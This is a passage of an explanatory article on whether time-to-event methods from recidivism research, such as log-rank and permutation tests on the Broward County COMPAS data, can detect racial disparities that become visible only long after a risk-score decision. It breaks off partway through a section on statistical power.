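# Can Long-Follow-Up Disparity Tests from Recidivism Research Detect Delayed Harms from AI Decision Systems?

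## What do short audits measure, and how can a harm come late?

A risk score is a number or category that a system assigns to a person to predict an outcome, such as a new arrest, a loan default or an illness. Courts, lenders, employers and hospitals use these scores to help decide whom to release, lend to, hire or treat. A score may work better for some groups than for others, so researchers, journalists and public bodies audit these systems by comparing the scores, or the outcomes that follow, between groups such as Black and white defendants.

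Auditors usually make the comparison once. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers have traditionally treated fairness as a static property and evaluated it once on a fixed dataset. An audit of this type is a single-horizon audit, which covers decisions or outcomes at one fixed time, such as the day of the decision or two years after it.

Suppose that Black and white defendants leave jail with the same low risk score, and the two groups are rearrested at the same rate over the first six months but at different rates over two years. An auditor who stops at six months will miss the difference. A gap in later outcomes between groups whose members received the same score is called a within-score disparity. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) reports such a disparity among low-risk defendants in Broward County, Florida,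 which became statistically detectable only after about nine months.

### What the usual audits compute

Many systems turn a score into a label, such as "high risk" or "low risk". An auditor can then sort people into four cells by their label and whether the predicted event happened. The example below uses invented numbers, with 100 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High label, event happens (true positive, TP) | 30 | 15 |
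| High label, no event (false positive, FP) | 20 | 10 |
| Low label, event happens (false negative, FN) | 10 | 15 |
| Low label, no event (true negative, TN) | 40 | 60 |

The common fairness measures are all ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 33% | 14% |
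| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 25% | 50% |
| Event rate among high labels (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |
| Event rate among low labels | FN / (FN + TN) | 20% | 20% |

Statistical parity means equal selection rates across groups. An auditor can check it on the day of the decision because the calculation doesn't use outcomes. Error-rate balance means equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Calibration by group means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group. Predictive parity applies this condition only to people with a high label, whose event rate is called the positive predictive value (PPV). The invented score satisfies calibration exactly but fails error-rate balance by a wide margin and gives group A twice as many high labels.

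Audits of real systems use the same method. In *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, Lum and Shah (2019) examined a tool that helped decide which defendants could enter a supervised release programme before trial. About 11% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants fell into the highest risk category, which made them ineligible. Among released defendants with no new felony arrest, 7% of Black and 3% of white defendants were in that category. The tool was also poorly calibrated across groups, since in every category but the lowest, white defendants had fewer new felony arrests than Black and Hispanic defendants with the same rating.

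The outcome in that audit was a felony arrest before the case ended. Follow-up, the period after a decision in which researchers observe a person's outcomes, therefore ended with the case, and an arrest one month after a plea did not count. Courts had released 47,370 of the 92,004 defendants in the data, and Lum and Shah could compute the outcome-based measures only for those released.

### The COMPAS dispute

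The best-known disagreement over these measures concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk score from Northpointe. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the score's use in Broward County, where officials mainly consult it when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Its technical account, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the counts needed to calculate all the measures. ProPublica merged the medium and high categories into one "higher risk" label.

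| Outcome within two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among higher-risk labels | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest among low labels | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica focused on the error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk. Northpointe replied that predictive parity was the right standard, and that 63% and 59% were close enough to meet it.

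Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper whose first version appeared in October 2016, proved that the two standards conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have a new arrest. As a share of the whole group, the people whom the score flags correctly make up p × (1 − FNR), and those whom it flags wrongly make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together gives

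FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, only the first factor in the equation can differ between them, so the false positive rate must differ whenever the base rate does. With the Broward base rates of 51.4% and 39.4%, a hypothetical score with a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups would have a false positive rate of 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Redesigning the score cannot remove that gap while keeping PPV and the false negative rate equal across the groups, unless the new score makes no mistakes.

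Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result for scores that are probabilities rather than labels. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the event, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can nearly meet all three only if one of those cases nearly holds.

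The choice between the measures matters in practice. Chouldechova considered a policy in which a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a defendant's penalty. Among people who would not be arrested again, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the added amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an added penalty of twelve months, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not be.

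All these figures use a two-year cut-off. ProPublica took it from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a prediction of new offences within two years. ProPublica also cited a federal study that found most people who reoffended did so in that period. Northpointe's defence and Chouldechova's data used the same window. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose theorem is abstract, described the outcome for defendants as an arrest "within some fixed time window".

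Han and colleagues make the cut-off explicit by rewriting the measures in terms of T, the time from release to a new arrest. The false positive rate becomes the probability of a higher-risk label among people with T greater than two years, and calibration becomes a comparison of the probability that T is two years or less. A defendant with a high label and a new arrest in month 20 is a false positive in a six-month audit and a true positive in a two-year audit. Changing the cut-off also changes the base rates and the amount of conflict that Chouldechova's equation imposes. Of the measures above, only the selection rate does not depend on the cut-off.

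ProPublica looked at timing in another part of its analysis, using a Cox model, a regression that compares rates of new arrest among people not yet rearrested. It reported higher rates for Black defendants in every risk category. The coefficients imply a rate about 32% higher than for white defendants in the low category, 11% higher in the medium category and 9% higher in the high category, although the difference between categories falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. These results already suggested in 2016 that the gap was largest among people with low scores, but Barenstein (2019) observes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the two-year error rates drew most of the attention.

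### Recording when an event happens

A time-to-event design records when the event happens to each person and uses the whole follow-up period, so it keeps information that a fixed cut-off discards. The methods come from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that began with the study of deaths, so the term "survival" is used even when the event is an arrest or a missed payment.

The six people below are invented. All have the same low risk score, and follow-up starts on the day each is released.

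| Person | Group | Months of follow-up | Reason follow-up ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 4 | New arrest |
| Ben | A | 14 | New arrest |
| Carl | A | 24 | End of the two-year study, no arrest |
| Dina | B | 5 | New arrest |
| Ed | B | 9 | Return to custody for missed probation meetings |
| Fay | B | 16 | End of data collection, no arrest |

At six months each group has one new arrest among three people, so a short audit finds no difference. At two years group A has two, but group B's count is unknown because Ed and Fay left the data too early. Group B's arrest rate is 100% if the auditor drops them and 33% if the auditor counts them as free of arrest.

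Fay's record is an example of censoring, which means that observation of a person ends before the event is seen. Her time to a new arrest is unknown, but it is longer than 16 months, and a survival curve uses that lower bound. The curve plots the share of a group that has not yet had the event against time. It starts at 100%, and at each event the statistician multiplies its current value by the share of people still under observation who get past that moment without the event. Group A's curve falls to 67% in month 4 and to 33% in month 14, when Ben is one of two people left. Group B's curve falls to 67% in month 5 and stays there until month 16, after which no one is left to follow. The curves match at six months and are far apart at fourteen, although three people per group are too few to support any conclusion.

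The hazard is the rate of new events among people who have not yet had one. Group A has two arrests in 42 person-months of follow-up and group B has one in 30, which gives a hazard ratio of about 1.4. A single ratio like this averages over the whole period. In the first six months the two rates are almost identical, at one arrest in 16 person-months and one in 17, so the difference comes from the later months.

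Ed's return to custody is a competing event, one that prevents the event of interest or changes its chance, much as early repayment of a loan rules out a later default. An analyst can treat Ed as censored, as the curve above does, but this assumes that people who return to custody would otherwise have had new arrests at the same rate as those who stayed out. If probation officers mostly send back people who were heading for an arrest, the assumption fails and the curve understates the risk of a new arrest. The analyst can instead use the cumulative incidence, which *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) defines as the proportion of people who experience a given event by a given time. It counts only arrests that come before any competing event, so it requires no assumption about what Ed would have done. However, a rise in one type of event lowers the incidence of the others,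 so a group could show fewer arrests simply because more of its members were back in custody.

A censoring error affected the COMPAS dispute itself. ProPublica collected arrest records up to April 1, 2016, so anyone who received a score after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. Its two-year dataset left out such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. Barenstein found 998 defendants who were included only because of this rule. Without them, the two-year rearrest rate drops from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates do not change, since they depend only on people without a new arrest, whom ProPublica had selected correctly. The calibration figures do change. Among defendants with low scores, the rearrest rate falls from 35% to 27% for Black defendants and from 29% to 22% for white defendants. A gap of five or six points remains, but the rates themselves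 were too high in a dataset that dozens of later papers could reuse. The Cox model did not need the two-year rule. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that this method can include people with shorter follow-up because it takes time into account.

An auditor can use survival curves to measure a within-score disparity, the difference between two groups' curves among people with the same score, at every month of follow-up. A single-horizon audit measures it at only one point in time. Fairness research has made little use of measurements across the full follow-up period. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper from biostatisticians at Duke University, notes that most fairness metrics address yes-or-no outcomes and that time-to-event analysis has received limited attention.

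### Three meanings of "delayed"

A harm's delay can be measured from more than one starting point. The example above counts time from the day each person was released. Month nine falls in late 2013 for one defendant and in 2015 for another, and the analysis treats the two dates as the same point in time.

The time since a model was deployed is separate from the time each patient is followed. A model that works equally well for all groups when a hospital installs it may no longer do so five years later, because patients, treatments or record-keeping have changed. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift. They trained models on 2013 surgery records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then checked the gaps between groups every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Although the study spans a decade, its outcomes were death, readmission and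 pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. It could therefore detect that a model had become less fair by 2020, but not a harm that reached patients in the third month after surgery. A study that followed only the 2014 patients for ten years could detect that later harm but would miss the drift.

Past decisions can also change the people a system decides about next. If a lender refuses most applicants from one neighbourhood, they build up less credit history, and their scores may be lower when they apply again. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, give an example from policing in which more officers in one area record more incidents there, and the records then justify sending more officers. Researchers usually discuss such feedback as "long-term fairness". According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central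 finding of that work is that requiring fairness in each round of decisions may not secure it over the whole period, and may even hurt the disadvantaged group. Following each person from one decision to one event does not capture this kind of delay, which runs over successive rounds of decisions.

In their recidivism test, Han and colleagues measured time only from each defendant's first release. They pooled defendants scored in 2013 and 2014 by time since that release, with a maximum possible follow-up of 39 months. A gap that appears in month nine of such data is therefore a gap in the ninth month after release. We can't learn from it whether COMPAS itself became less fair between 2013 and 2016, or whether its earlier scores changed who came before the court again.

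## How does the recidivism test work, and what did it find?

Han and colleagues tested whether a COMPAS score fully accounts for the connection between a defendant's race and the time until a new arrest. If it does, Black and white defendants with the same score should be rearrested at the same pace. If they aren't, something the score does not capture must also affect the timing. The researchers formalized this reasoning in a causal diagram and checked its prediction against ProPublica's records with a version of the log-rank test, a standard tool of survival analysis. The paper first appeared in April 2025. A revision in October 2026 replaced the original test with a stricter one and moved the main result from about seven months after release to about nine.

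### The causal diagram

A causal diagram consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second, and a missing arrow is an assumption that it does not. This diagram has five variables.

| Variable | Symbol | Meaning in the COMPAS data |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived race | D | Black or white, as the county sheriff's office recorded it |
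| Context | U | Housing, employment, social support and other circumstances, none of which the data contain |
| Score category | M | Low, medium or high |
| Time to rearrest | τ | Time from release to a new arrest for a crime |
| Time to return to custody | τ′ | Time from release to a return for a non-criminal violation, such as missed probation meetings |

Race may influence the score category, which may in turn influence both event times because officials use it when deciding how to treat a defendant. Han and colleagues use the category as a proxy for that decision, so two low-risk defendants count as having had the same treatment even if one met a lenient judge and the other a harsh one.

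Context is linked to race because Black and white defendants in the same county often live in different circumstances. It may also affect both event times directly. Some of these circumstances affect the score through the COMPAS questionnaire, which Barenstein notes has more than 130 questions. The arrows from context to the event times represent any influence that doesn't pass through the score.

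The diagram has no arrow from race to either event time, so race can be connected with a new arrest only through the score or through context. An employer who rejects a Black applicant because of race fits the diagram, since employment is part of context. Police officers who stop Black residents more often fit it only if policing also counts as context. The causal interpretation of the results depends on there being no other path from race to arrest, which is a strong assumption when the outcome depends on whom the police arrest.

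### Interventional parity and the null hypothesis

Causal researchers write do(D = d) for an intervention that sets a variable to a value, as opposed to merely observing that value. Here the intervention would change the race that officials, employers and others perceive. Interventional parity is the condition that setting perceived race to one value or another leaves the distribution of event times within a score group unchanged. For every time t and every category m,

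P(τ > t | do(D = Black), M = m) = P(τ > t | do(D = white), M = m)

Each side is the probability of remaining free of a new arrest beyond time t. The condition applies only to a group's distribution of times, so parity would still hold if a change in perceived race brought some people's arrests forward and pushed others' back by a matching amount. The category m is the one that people would receive after the intervention. Since race may affect the score, the low-risk group may contain different people under each setting of perceived race.

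Nobody can run this experiment on defendants, so Han and colleagues test a null hypothesis that would guarantee parity. The hypothesis is that context does not directly affect the time to rearrest or the time to return to custody. In the diagram, this means deleting the two arrows from context to the event times.

After the deletion, every route from race to the time of rearrest passes through the score category. Among people in one category that route is closed, because the category no longer varies. Race then carries no information about when a new arrest will come, and

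P(τ > t | do(D = d), M = m) = P(τ > t | D = d, M = m) = P(τ > t | M = m)

The left-hand expression, which describes an experiment, equals the middle one, which describes ordinary records, because within a category no hidden common cause remains that could make race and rearrest times vary together. The right-hand expression does not include race because race adds no information about rearrest times once the category is known. Its value is therefore the same for Black and white defendants, so interventional parity holds and the two survival curves within each category must coincide.

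An analyst can check this prediction without any information on housing or jobs. If the curves for Black and white defendants in the same category differ by more than chance allows, and the rest of the diagram is right, the null hypothesis is false.

A difference between the curves is evidence against the null hypothesis, but matching curves in a score category are only weak evidence that the score captures everything that matters there. For example, unstable housing might speed up rearrest but be equally common among Black and white defendants with the same score. The null hypothesis would then be false, because context affects the event times, yet the two curves would still coincide.

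### Building the log-rank statistic

Survival curves from real data never match exactly, so the analyst uses the log-rank test to measure how far apart they are compared with what chance would produce. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) explains the test's logic through its null hypothesis, which is that both groups face the same risk. If that is true, then each time an event happens, the chance that it falls in a given group equals that group's share of the people still at risk.

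In an invented example, 1,000 people in a low-risk group are still under observation without a new arrest on day 100 after release. Of these, 400 are Black and 600 are white. Five people are arrested that day, three of whom are Black.

Let N be the number at risk, N_B and N_W the numbers of Black and white people among them, and O the number of arrests that day. The expected number of arrests among Black defendants is

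E = O × N_B / N = 5 × 400 / 1,000 = 2

The observed number is three, so the day contributes an excess of one. That is hardly surprising with so few arrests. The size of a typical chance deviation comes from the variance,

V = N_B × N_W × O × (N − O) / [N² × (N − 1)]

which is about 1.2 here. It is the variance one would get from drawing five names out of a hat that holds 400 Black and 600 white people. Its square root is about 1.1, so an excess of one is slightly less than a typical fluctuation.

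A single day can't settle anything, and the test adds up all the days that have an arrest. At follow-up time t the statistic is

z(t) = (sum of O_B − E up to t) / √(sum of V up to t)

where O_B is the observed number of arrests among Black defendants on each day. Suppose that by day 200 the invented group has had 120 arrests, 60 of them among Black defendants, who have made up about 40% of those at risk throughout. The expected number is 48 and the summed variance is about 28.8, so z(200) = 12 / √28.8, or about 2.24. If the risks were equal, a value this far from zero in either direction would occur about 2.5% of the time at a single planned look.

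Censored people need no special handling. A defendant who returns to custody on day 150 counts as at risk on every earlier day and leaves the count afterwards. This relies on the same assumption as the earlier example, which treated Ed's return to custody as censoring.

The same totals give a rough hazard ratio. In the example, Black defendants have 60 / 48 = 1.25 times the expected number of arrests and white defendants have 60 / 72 = 0.83 times, so Black defendants are arrested at about 1.5 times the rate of white defendants. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a classic guide for medical researchers, uses this shortcut to compare death rates.

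In their 2025 version, Han and colleagues listed proportional hazards, meaning a hazard ratio that stays constant over time, among the assumptions needed for the test to be valid. The null hypothesis already guarantees this, because two identical curves have a hazard ratio of one throughout. The assumption matters for the test's power, or its chance of finding a real difference. *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials* describes the log-rank test as the most powerful choice when hazards are proportional, but warns that it can miss a difference when the curves cross. In that case, early excess arrests in one group cancel later excess arrests in the other. An analyst who looks only at the final value of z will overlook this difference, but tracking z(t) throughout may reveal it at its peak.

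### Testing every follow-up time at once

Tracking the statistic over time raises the risk of a false alarm. A z threshold of 1.96 gives a 5% risk at one planned look, and each additional look adds to it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly this risk grows when researchers repeatedly test two equally good treatments at the 5% level.

| Number of looks at the accumulating data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
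|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The longest follow-up in the COMPAS data is 39 months, or nearly 1,200 days. If an analyst computed a p-value for every day and looked for the first one below 5%, Pocock's figures suggest that the chance of a false alarm would be about even.

Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold at each look. With ten planned looks, a result needs a p-value of 0.0106 or lower to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The p-value of 0.025 on day 200 for the invented group above would be significant in a single planned test, but not at this threshold.

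The revised study by Han and colleagues lets the data determine the threshold by means of a permutation test. It works within one score category at a time:

1. Compute z(t) over the whole of follow-up and note its largest absolute value.
2. Keep each person's follow-up time and the reason it ended, but shuffle the race labels at random among the people in the category.
3. Compute z(t) again with the shuffled labels and note the new largest value.
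4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest value is at least as big as the real one.

The earlier example of survival curves, with its six invented people, is small enough to check every possible shuffle. Ana, Dina and Ben had new arrests in months 4, 5 and 14, and Ed, Carl and Fay had none before their follow-up ended. There are 20 ways to label three of the six people A and the other three B. With the real labels, the largest absolute value of z(t) is 1.0, reached at Ana's arrest. All 20 arrangements reach at least 1.0, so the p-value is 1 and the data contain no sign of a difference. The two most extreme arrangements put all three arrests in one group and reach about 2.1. Even they would have a p-value of 10% (2 of 20), so no pattern among six people could be significant at the 5% level.

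In a larger sample, the analyst also uses the largest values from the shuffles to set a threshold, which is the value that only 5% of them exceed. The statistic crosses this threshold during follow-up only if its largest value does, so when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of any crossing is about 5%, however many days the analyst examines. The first day on which the real z(t) crosses the threshold is the detectability onset, the earliest follow-up time at which the disparity is statistically significant after correction for testing at many times.

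The Bonferroni correction is cruder and divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each would have to reach a p-value of 0.00005, which *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* describes as practically ruling out any detection. That review recommends permutation of the largest statistic for a similar problem in radiotherapy research, where doctors test thousands of neighbouring points in the body. Neighbouring points resemble each other, and so do neighbouring days of follow-up. The statistic on day 271 rests on almost the same arrests as the statistic on day 270, so the two should not count as separate chances of error. Shuffling labels preserves this overlap, so the threshold rises only as much as necessary.

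Shuffling the labels is valid only if they are interchangeable when the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the diagram has no direct arrows from race or context to the event times, so within a score category, a person's race is unrelated to both the time of rearrest and the time of return to custody. Every assignment of the labels to the observed records is therefore equally likely.

The null hypothesis therefore has to cover returns to custody as well as arrests. *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-wide Studies* (2013) makes the general point that the permutation version of the log-rank test depends on equal censoring in the two groups.

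The permutation test requires similar censoring in both groups, meaning that follow-up must be cut short in similar ways. *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-wide Studies* contrasts it with a conditional version that doesn't have this requirement. If probation officers sent Black defendants back to custody sooner than white defendants with the same score, the shuffled datasets would no longer show exactly what to expect by chance. The two groups must also have left jail at similar dates to have similar maximum follow-up before data collection ended. Moderate violations may have little effect on the test's accuracy. *More powerful logrank permutation tests for two-sample survival data* (2018) cites simulations in which permutation tests performed well in finite samples even with unequal censoring.

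### The Broward County data

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 random cases found that 3.75% were matched incorrectly. If such errors are equally common among Black and white defendants, they tend to make any difference between the groups look smaller.

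ProPublica counted a new arrest if it led to a jail booking for a crime committed after the one that prompted the score. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing. This outcome records contact with the police and the jail, so it measures new crime imperfectly.

Han and colleagues analysed 8,690 Black and white defendants, of whom 2,410 were arrested again during follow-up. The median potential follow-up, the time from release to the end of data collection whether or not an event cut it short, was 27 months. The sample is almost the same size as the one in ProPublica's own Cox model, which included 8,716 Black and white defendants.

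The two analyses measure follow-up time differently. ProPublica stopped counting time whenever a defendant was in custody and resumed afterwards, so its model has 13,344 observations for 10,314 people. Han and colleagues follow each person from the first release until any return to custody, so they don't count arrests after a later release. This helps explain why only 28% of their sample had a new arrest, compared with about a third of the defendants in ProPublica's full file.

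The cut-off error that Barenstein found does not affect the study, because it occurs only in ProPublica's separate two-year files. Even someone scored on the last day of 2014 could be followed for up to 15 months, so the end of data collection cuts few people's follow-up short before month nine.

### The gap in the low-risk group

Only the low-risk category showed a significant difference between Black and white defendants.

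| Score category | Adjusted p-value | Detectability onset |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 4) | 0.0005 | Day 270 |
| Medium (5 to 7) | 0.41 | None |
| High (8 to 10) | 0.66 | None |

A p-value of 0.0005 means that about one shuffle in 2,000 produced a largest value as extreme as the real one. Multiplying it by three, to further allow for testing three categories, would still give only 0.0015.

As in ProPublica's analysis, low-risk Black defendants had new arrests at a higher rate than low-risk white defendants. The adjusted hazard ratio in the new study was 1.25, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.43. ProPublica's model, which controlled only for score category, implied a ratio of 1.32. That is within the interval, so the new study largely confirms the size of a difference that was already visible in 2016. It mainly adds a formal link to a causal hypothesis and a date for when the gap becomes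 detectable.

The share of people with a new arrest differed between the two groups by up to 6.5 percentage points, which is roughly consistent with a hazard ratio of 1.25. If the ratio is constant, one group's survival curve equals the other's raised to the power of that ratio. In Barenstein's corrected data, 22% of low-risk white defendants were rearrested within two years, so 78% were not. Raising 0.78 to the power of 1.25 gives about 0.73, which implies a rearrest rate of 27% for low-risk Black defendants, the same rate as in the corrected data. Most low-risk defendants of both races had no new arrest, so the score's label was accurate for them.

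The accumulated evidence first crosses the threshold on day 270. That date depends on the number of defendants as well as on the gap, and it does not by itself show that the gap began in month nine.

There may be a small gap between racial groups in the medium and high categories that this sample can't distinguish from chance. A p-value of 0.41 means only that, if the labels were random, differences at least as large as the observed one would be common. ProPublica's hazard ratios for these categories were also slightly above one. In 2025 Han and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the lack of a significant difference, taking it as a sign that the scores "effectively capture recidivism patterns across racial groups".

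### Three checks on the result

The low-risk category covers scores from 1 to 4, so the gap could arise without bias in the scores. ProPublica found that white defendants' scores clustered at the bottom of the scale, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly across it. Black defendants in the low-risk category may therefore have more 3s and 4s and fewer 1s than white defendants in that category.

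A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of people with a score of 1 and 30% of people with a score of 4 have a new arrest, whatever their race. If 70% of low-risk white defendants have a score of 1 and the rest have a 4, their overall rearrest rate is 16%. If 40% of low-risk Black defendants have a 1 and the rest have a 4, their overall rate is 22%. The low-risk category then has a racial gap of six percentage points, even though Black and white defendants with the same score have the same rearrest rate.

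Han and colleagues addressed this by comparing defendants only within deciles, the individual scores from 1 to 10. The disparity in the low-risk group remained significant, but the evidence was much weaker, with the p-value rising from 0.0005 to 0.033. Part of the original signal probably came from the mix of scores within the category, although finer comparisons can also lose some statistical power. The comparison within deciles is more relevant to an audit of a risk score because it holds constant all the information the score provides. Its result is significant at the 5% level as a single test, but might not remain so after correction for multiple tests.

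Another check made small changes to the risk scores and repeated the analysis. This tested whether the finding depended on exactly who was rated low rather than medium risk, since a slightly different answer on the questionnaire could change a person's rating. The disparity in the low-risk group persisted.

The remaining check treated returns to custody as competing events instead of censoring them. According to *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials*, the log-rank test suits studies of the mechanism behind an event, while comparing cumulative incidence, usually with Gray's test, suits the practical question of whether one group is more likely to have had the event by the end of the study. Han and colleagues found that the low-risk disparity persisted under this competing-risks analysis, so it does not depend on how the analyst handles returns to custody.

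All three checks make it less likely that a particular analytical choice produced the gap. But they use the same defendants from one Florida county, so they can't show whether a similar gap exists elsewhere.

### What changed between the two versions

The revision kept the data source and the basic argument but altered the test, the causal vocabulary and the strength of the claims.

| | April 2025 | October 2026 |
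|---|---|---|
| Name of the fairness condition | Counterfactual parity | Interventional parity |
| Test over time | A separate log-rank p-value at each length of follow-up, with no correction | One permutation test on the largest value over follow-up |
| Low-risk gap becomes significant | After about seven months | After about nine months (day 270) |
| Medium and high categories | No significant gap (p above 0.1) | No significant gap (p = 0.41 and 0.66) |
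| Comparison at individual scores | Separate tests, with gaps at scores 3 and 4 only | A comparison within deciles, p = 0.033 |

The most consequential change is the correction for repeated looks. In 2025 Han and colleagues plotted the log-rank p-value against follow-up time and marked the stretches where it fell below 5%. The seven-month onset came from this kind of reading. Pocock's figures show that such a plot will often dip below 5% when no difference exists. ter Schure and colleagues make the same point about clinical trials, where standard tests lose their guarantee against false alarms if researchers may stop as soon as the results look good. The correction requires stronger evidence, which takes time to accumulate, so it alone would tend to push the onset later.

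The older version tested each score separately. This divided the defendants into ten groups with few people in each, and Han and colleagues acknowledged that limited data might explain why most scores showed no gap. Running that many tests also makes it more likely that one or two will be significant by chance. A single comparison that pools the evidence from within each decile avoids both problems.

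The change from "counterfactual" to "interventional" makes the name match what the test can measure. A counterfactual statement is about a particular person, such as whether a defendant who was rearrested in month ten would have stayed free with a different perceived race. The 2025 version described fairness this way, as an individual's outcome staying the same regardless of perceived race, but its equations already compared distributions across groups under an intervention. Given the diagram, records that show each person's outcome under only one perceived race can provide evidence about those distributions, but they can't show what would have happened to each individual.

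The claims in the abstract also became narrower. Han and colleagues' abstract for a 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, described a test of whether differences in recidivism arise from "algorithmic bias, contextual factors, or their interplay". The 2026 abstract describes a test of whether the risk assessment fully accounts for racial differences. A rejection supports the narrower claim more directly, because the test does not measure how much of the gap comes from the algorithm and how much from other factors.

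The language about time changed in the same direction. In the 2025 abstract, disparities "emerge with a longer follow-up period", while in the 2026 abstract a disparity "becomes detectable". The earlier abstract also suggested that disadvantages in housing, employment and social support "may accumulate and exacerbate recidivism risks over time", whereas the later one suggests only that they may shape recidivism. Neither version had data on these circumstances. The 2025 paper acknowledged that it could not verify whether socioeconomic factors were the source of the gap. The new test guards better against false alarms but adds no information about the source.

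## Does the disparity arise late, or is it only detected late?

The log-rank statistic accumulates evidence with each arrest, so a gap between two groups can exist from the first week but take months to become statistically significant. If the result is non-significant at month six, the data so far are compatible with equal rates, but they may be just as compatible with a sizeable gap.

In 2025 Han and colleagues made the stronger claim that unmeasured context had "limited or no influence" on racial differences during the first seven months. In the revision they acknowledge that shorter analyses "lack the power" to find the gap. The published numbers also partly indicate when the gap began.

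### How many arrests a constant gap needs

Suppose that low-risk Black defendants have new arrests at 1.25 times the rate of low-risk white defendants from the day of release. The low-risk category contains 2,179 Black and 2,362 white defendants, or 48% and 52%. About 48 of every 100 arrests would involve Black defendants if the rates were equal, and about 54 would if the ratio were 1.25. But chance alone typically shifts that count by about 5, so 100 arrests are far too few to reveal the gap.

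Let d be the number of arrests so far, and p1 and p2 the two groups' shares of the people at risk. Each arrest adds about p1 × p2 × ln(hazard ratio) to the expected excess and p1 × p2 to the variance, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the total excess by the square root of the total variance gives

expected z ≈ √(d × p1 × p2) × ln(hazard ratio)

If the ratio stays at 1.25, the expected z is 1.1 after 100 arrests, 2.2 after 400 and 3.3 after 901, the total for the low-risk category. The permutation test of Han and colleagues required a p-value of about 0.0047 on any single day, or a z of about 2.83. Solving the formula for d gives the number of arrests needed for the expected z to reach that threshold.

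| Constant hazard ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Arrests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Lower end of the study's confidence interval | About 4,300 |
| 1.25 | The study's adjusted estimate | About 640 |
| 1.30 | Crude ratio of the shares with a new arrest (22.6% and 17.3%) | About 465 |
| 1.43 | Upper end of the confidence interval | About 250 |

A constant gap would therefore go undetected until hundreds of arrests had been recorded. The date of detection is also weak evidence about the gap itself. As the range in the last column shows, the same constant disparity could have become detectable early in follow-up or not at all, within the study's margin of error.

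At these counts the chance of a significant result is only about even, because the actual z varies around its expected value. Researchers who plan trials usually want a chance of 80% or 90%, and they calculate the number of events with a formula by the statistician David Schoenfeld:

d = (threshold z + power z)² / [p1 × p2 × (ln hazard ratio)²]

The z-value for power is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* applies the formula to a heart-failure trial, where detecting a hazard ratio of about 0.85 with 80% power at the usual threshold requires 1,156 events. For the low-risk defendants, detecting a ratio of 1.25 with the same power at the stricter threshold of 2.83 requires about 1,080 arrests. The Broward data contain 901, so even the full follow-up had only about a 70% chance of detecting a constant gap of that size.

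An audit at six months would have had much less statistical power. If 250 low-risk defendants had new arrests by then, even an observed ratio of 1.4 would have fallen short of the corrected threshold.

### What the crossing on day 270 implies

The value of z on day 270 depends only on arrests up to that day, so the excess that pushed it over the threshold must have started building up before month nine.

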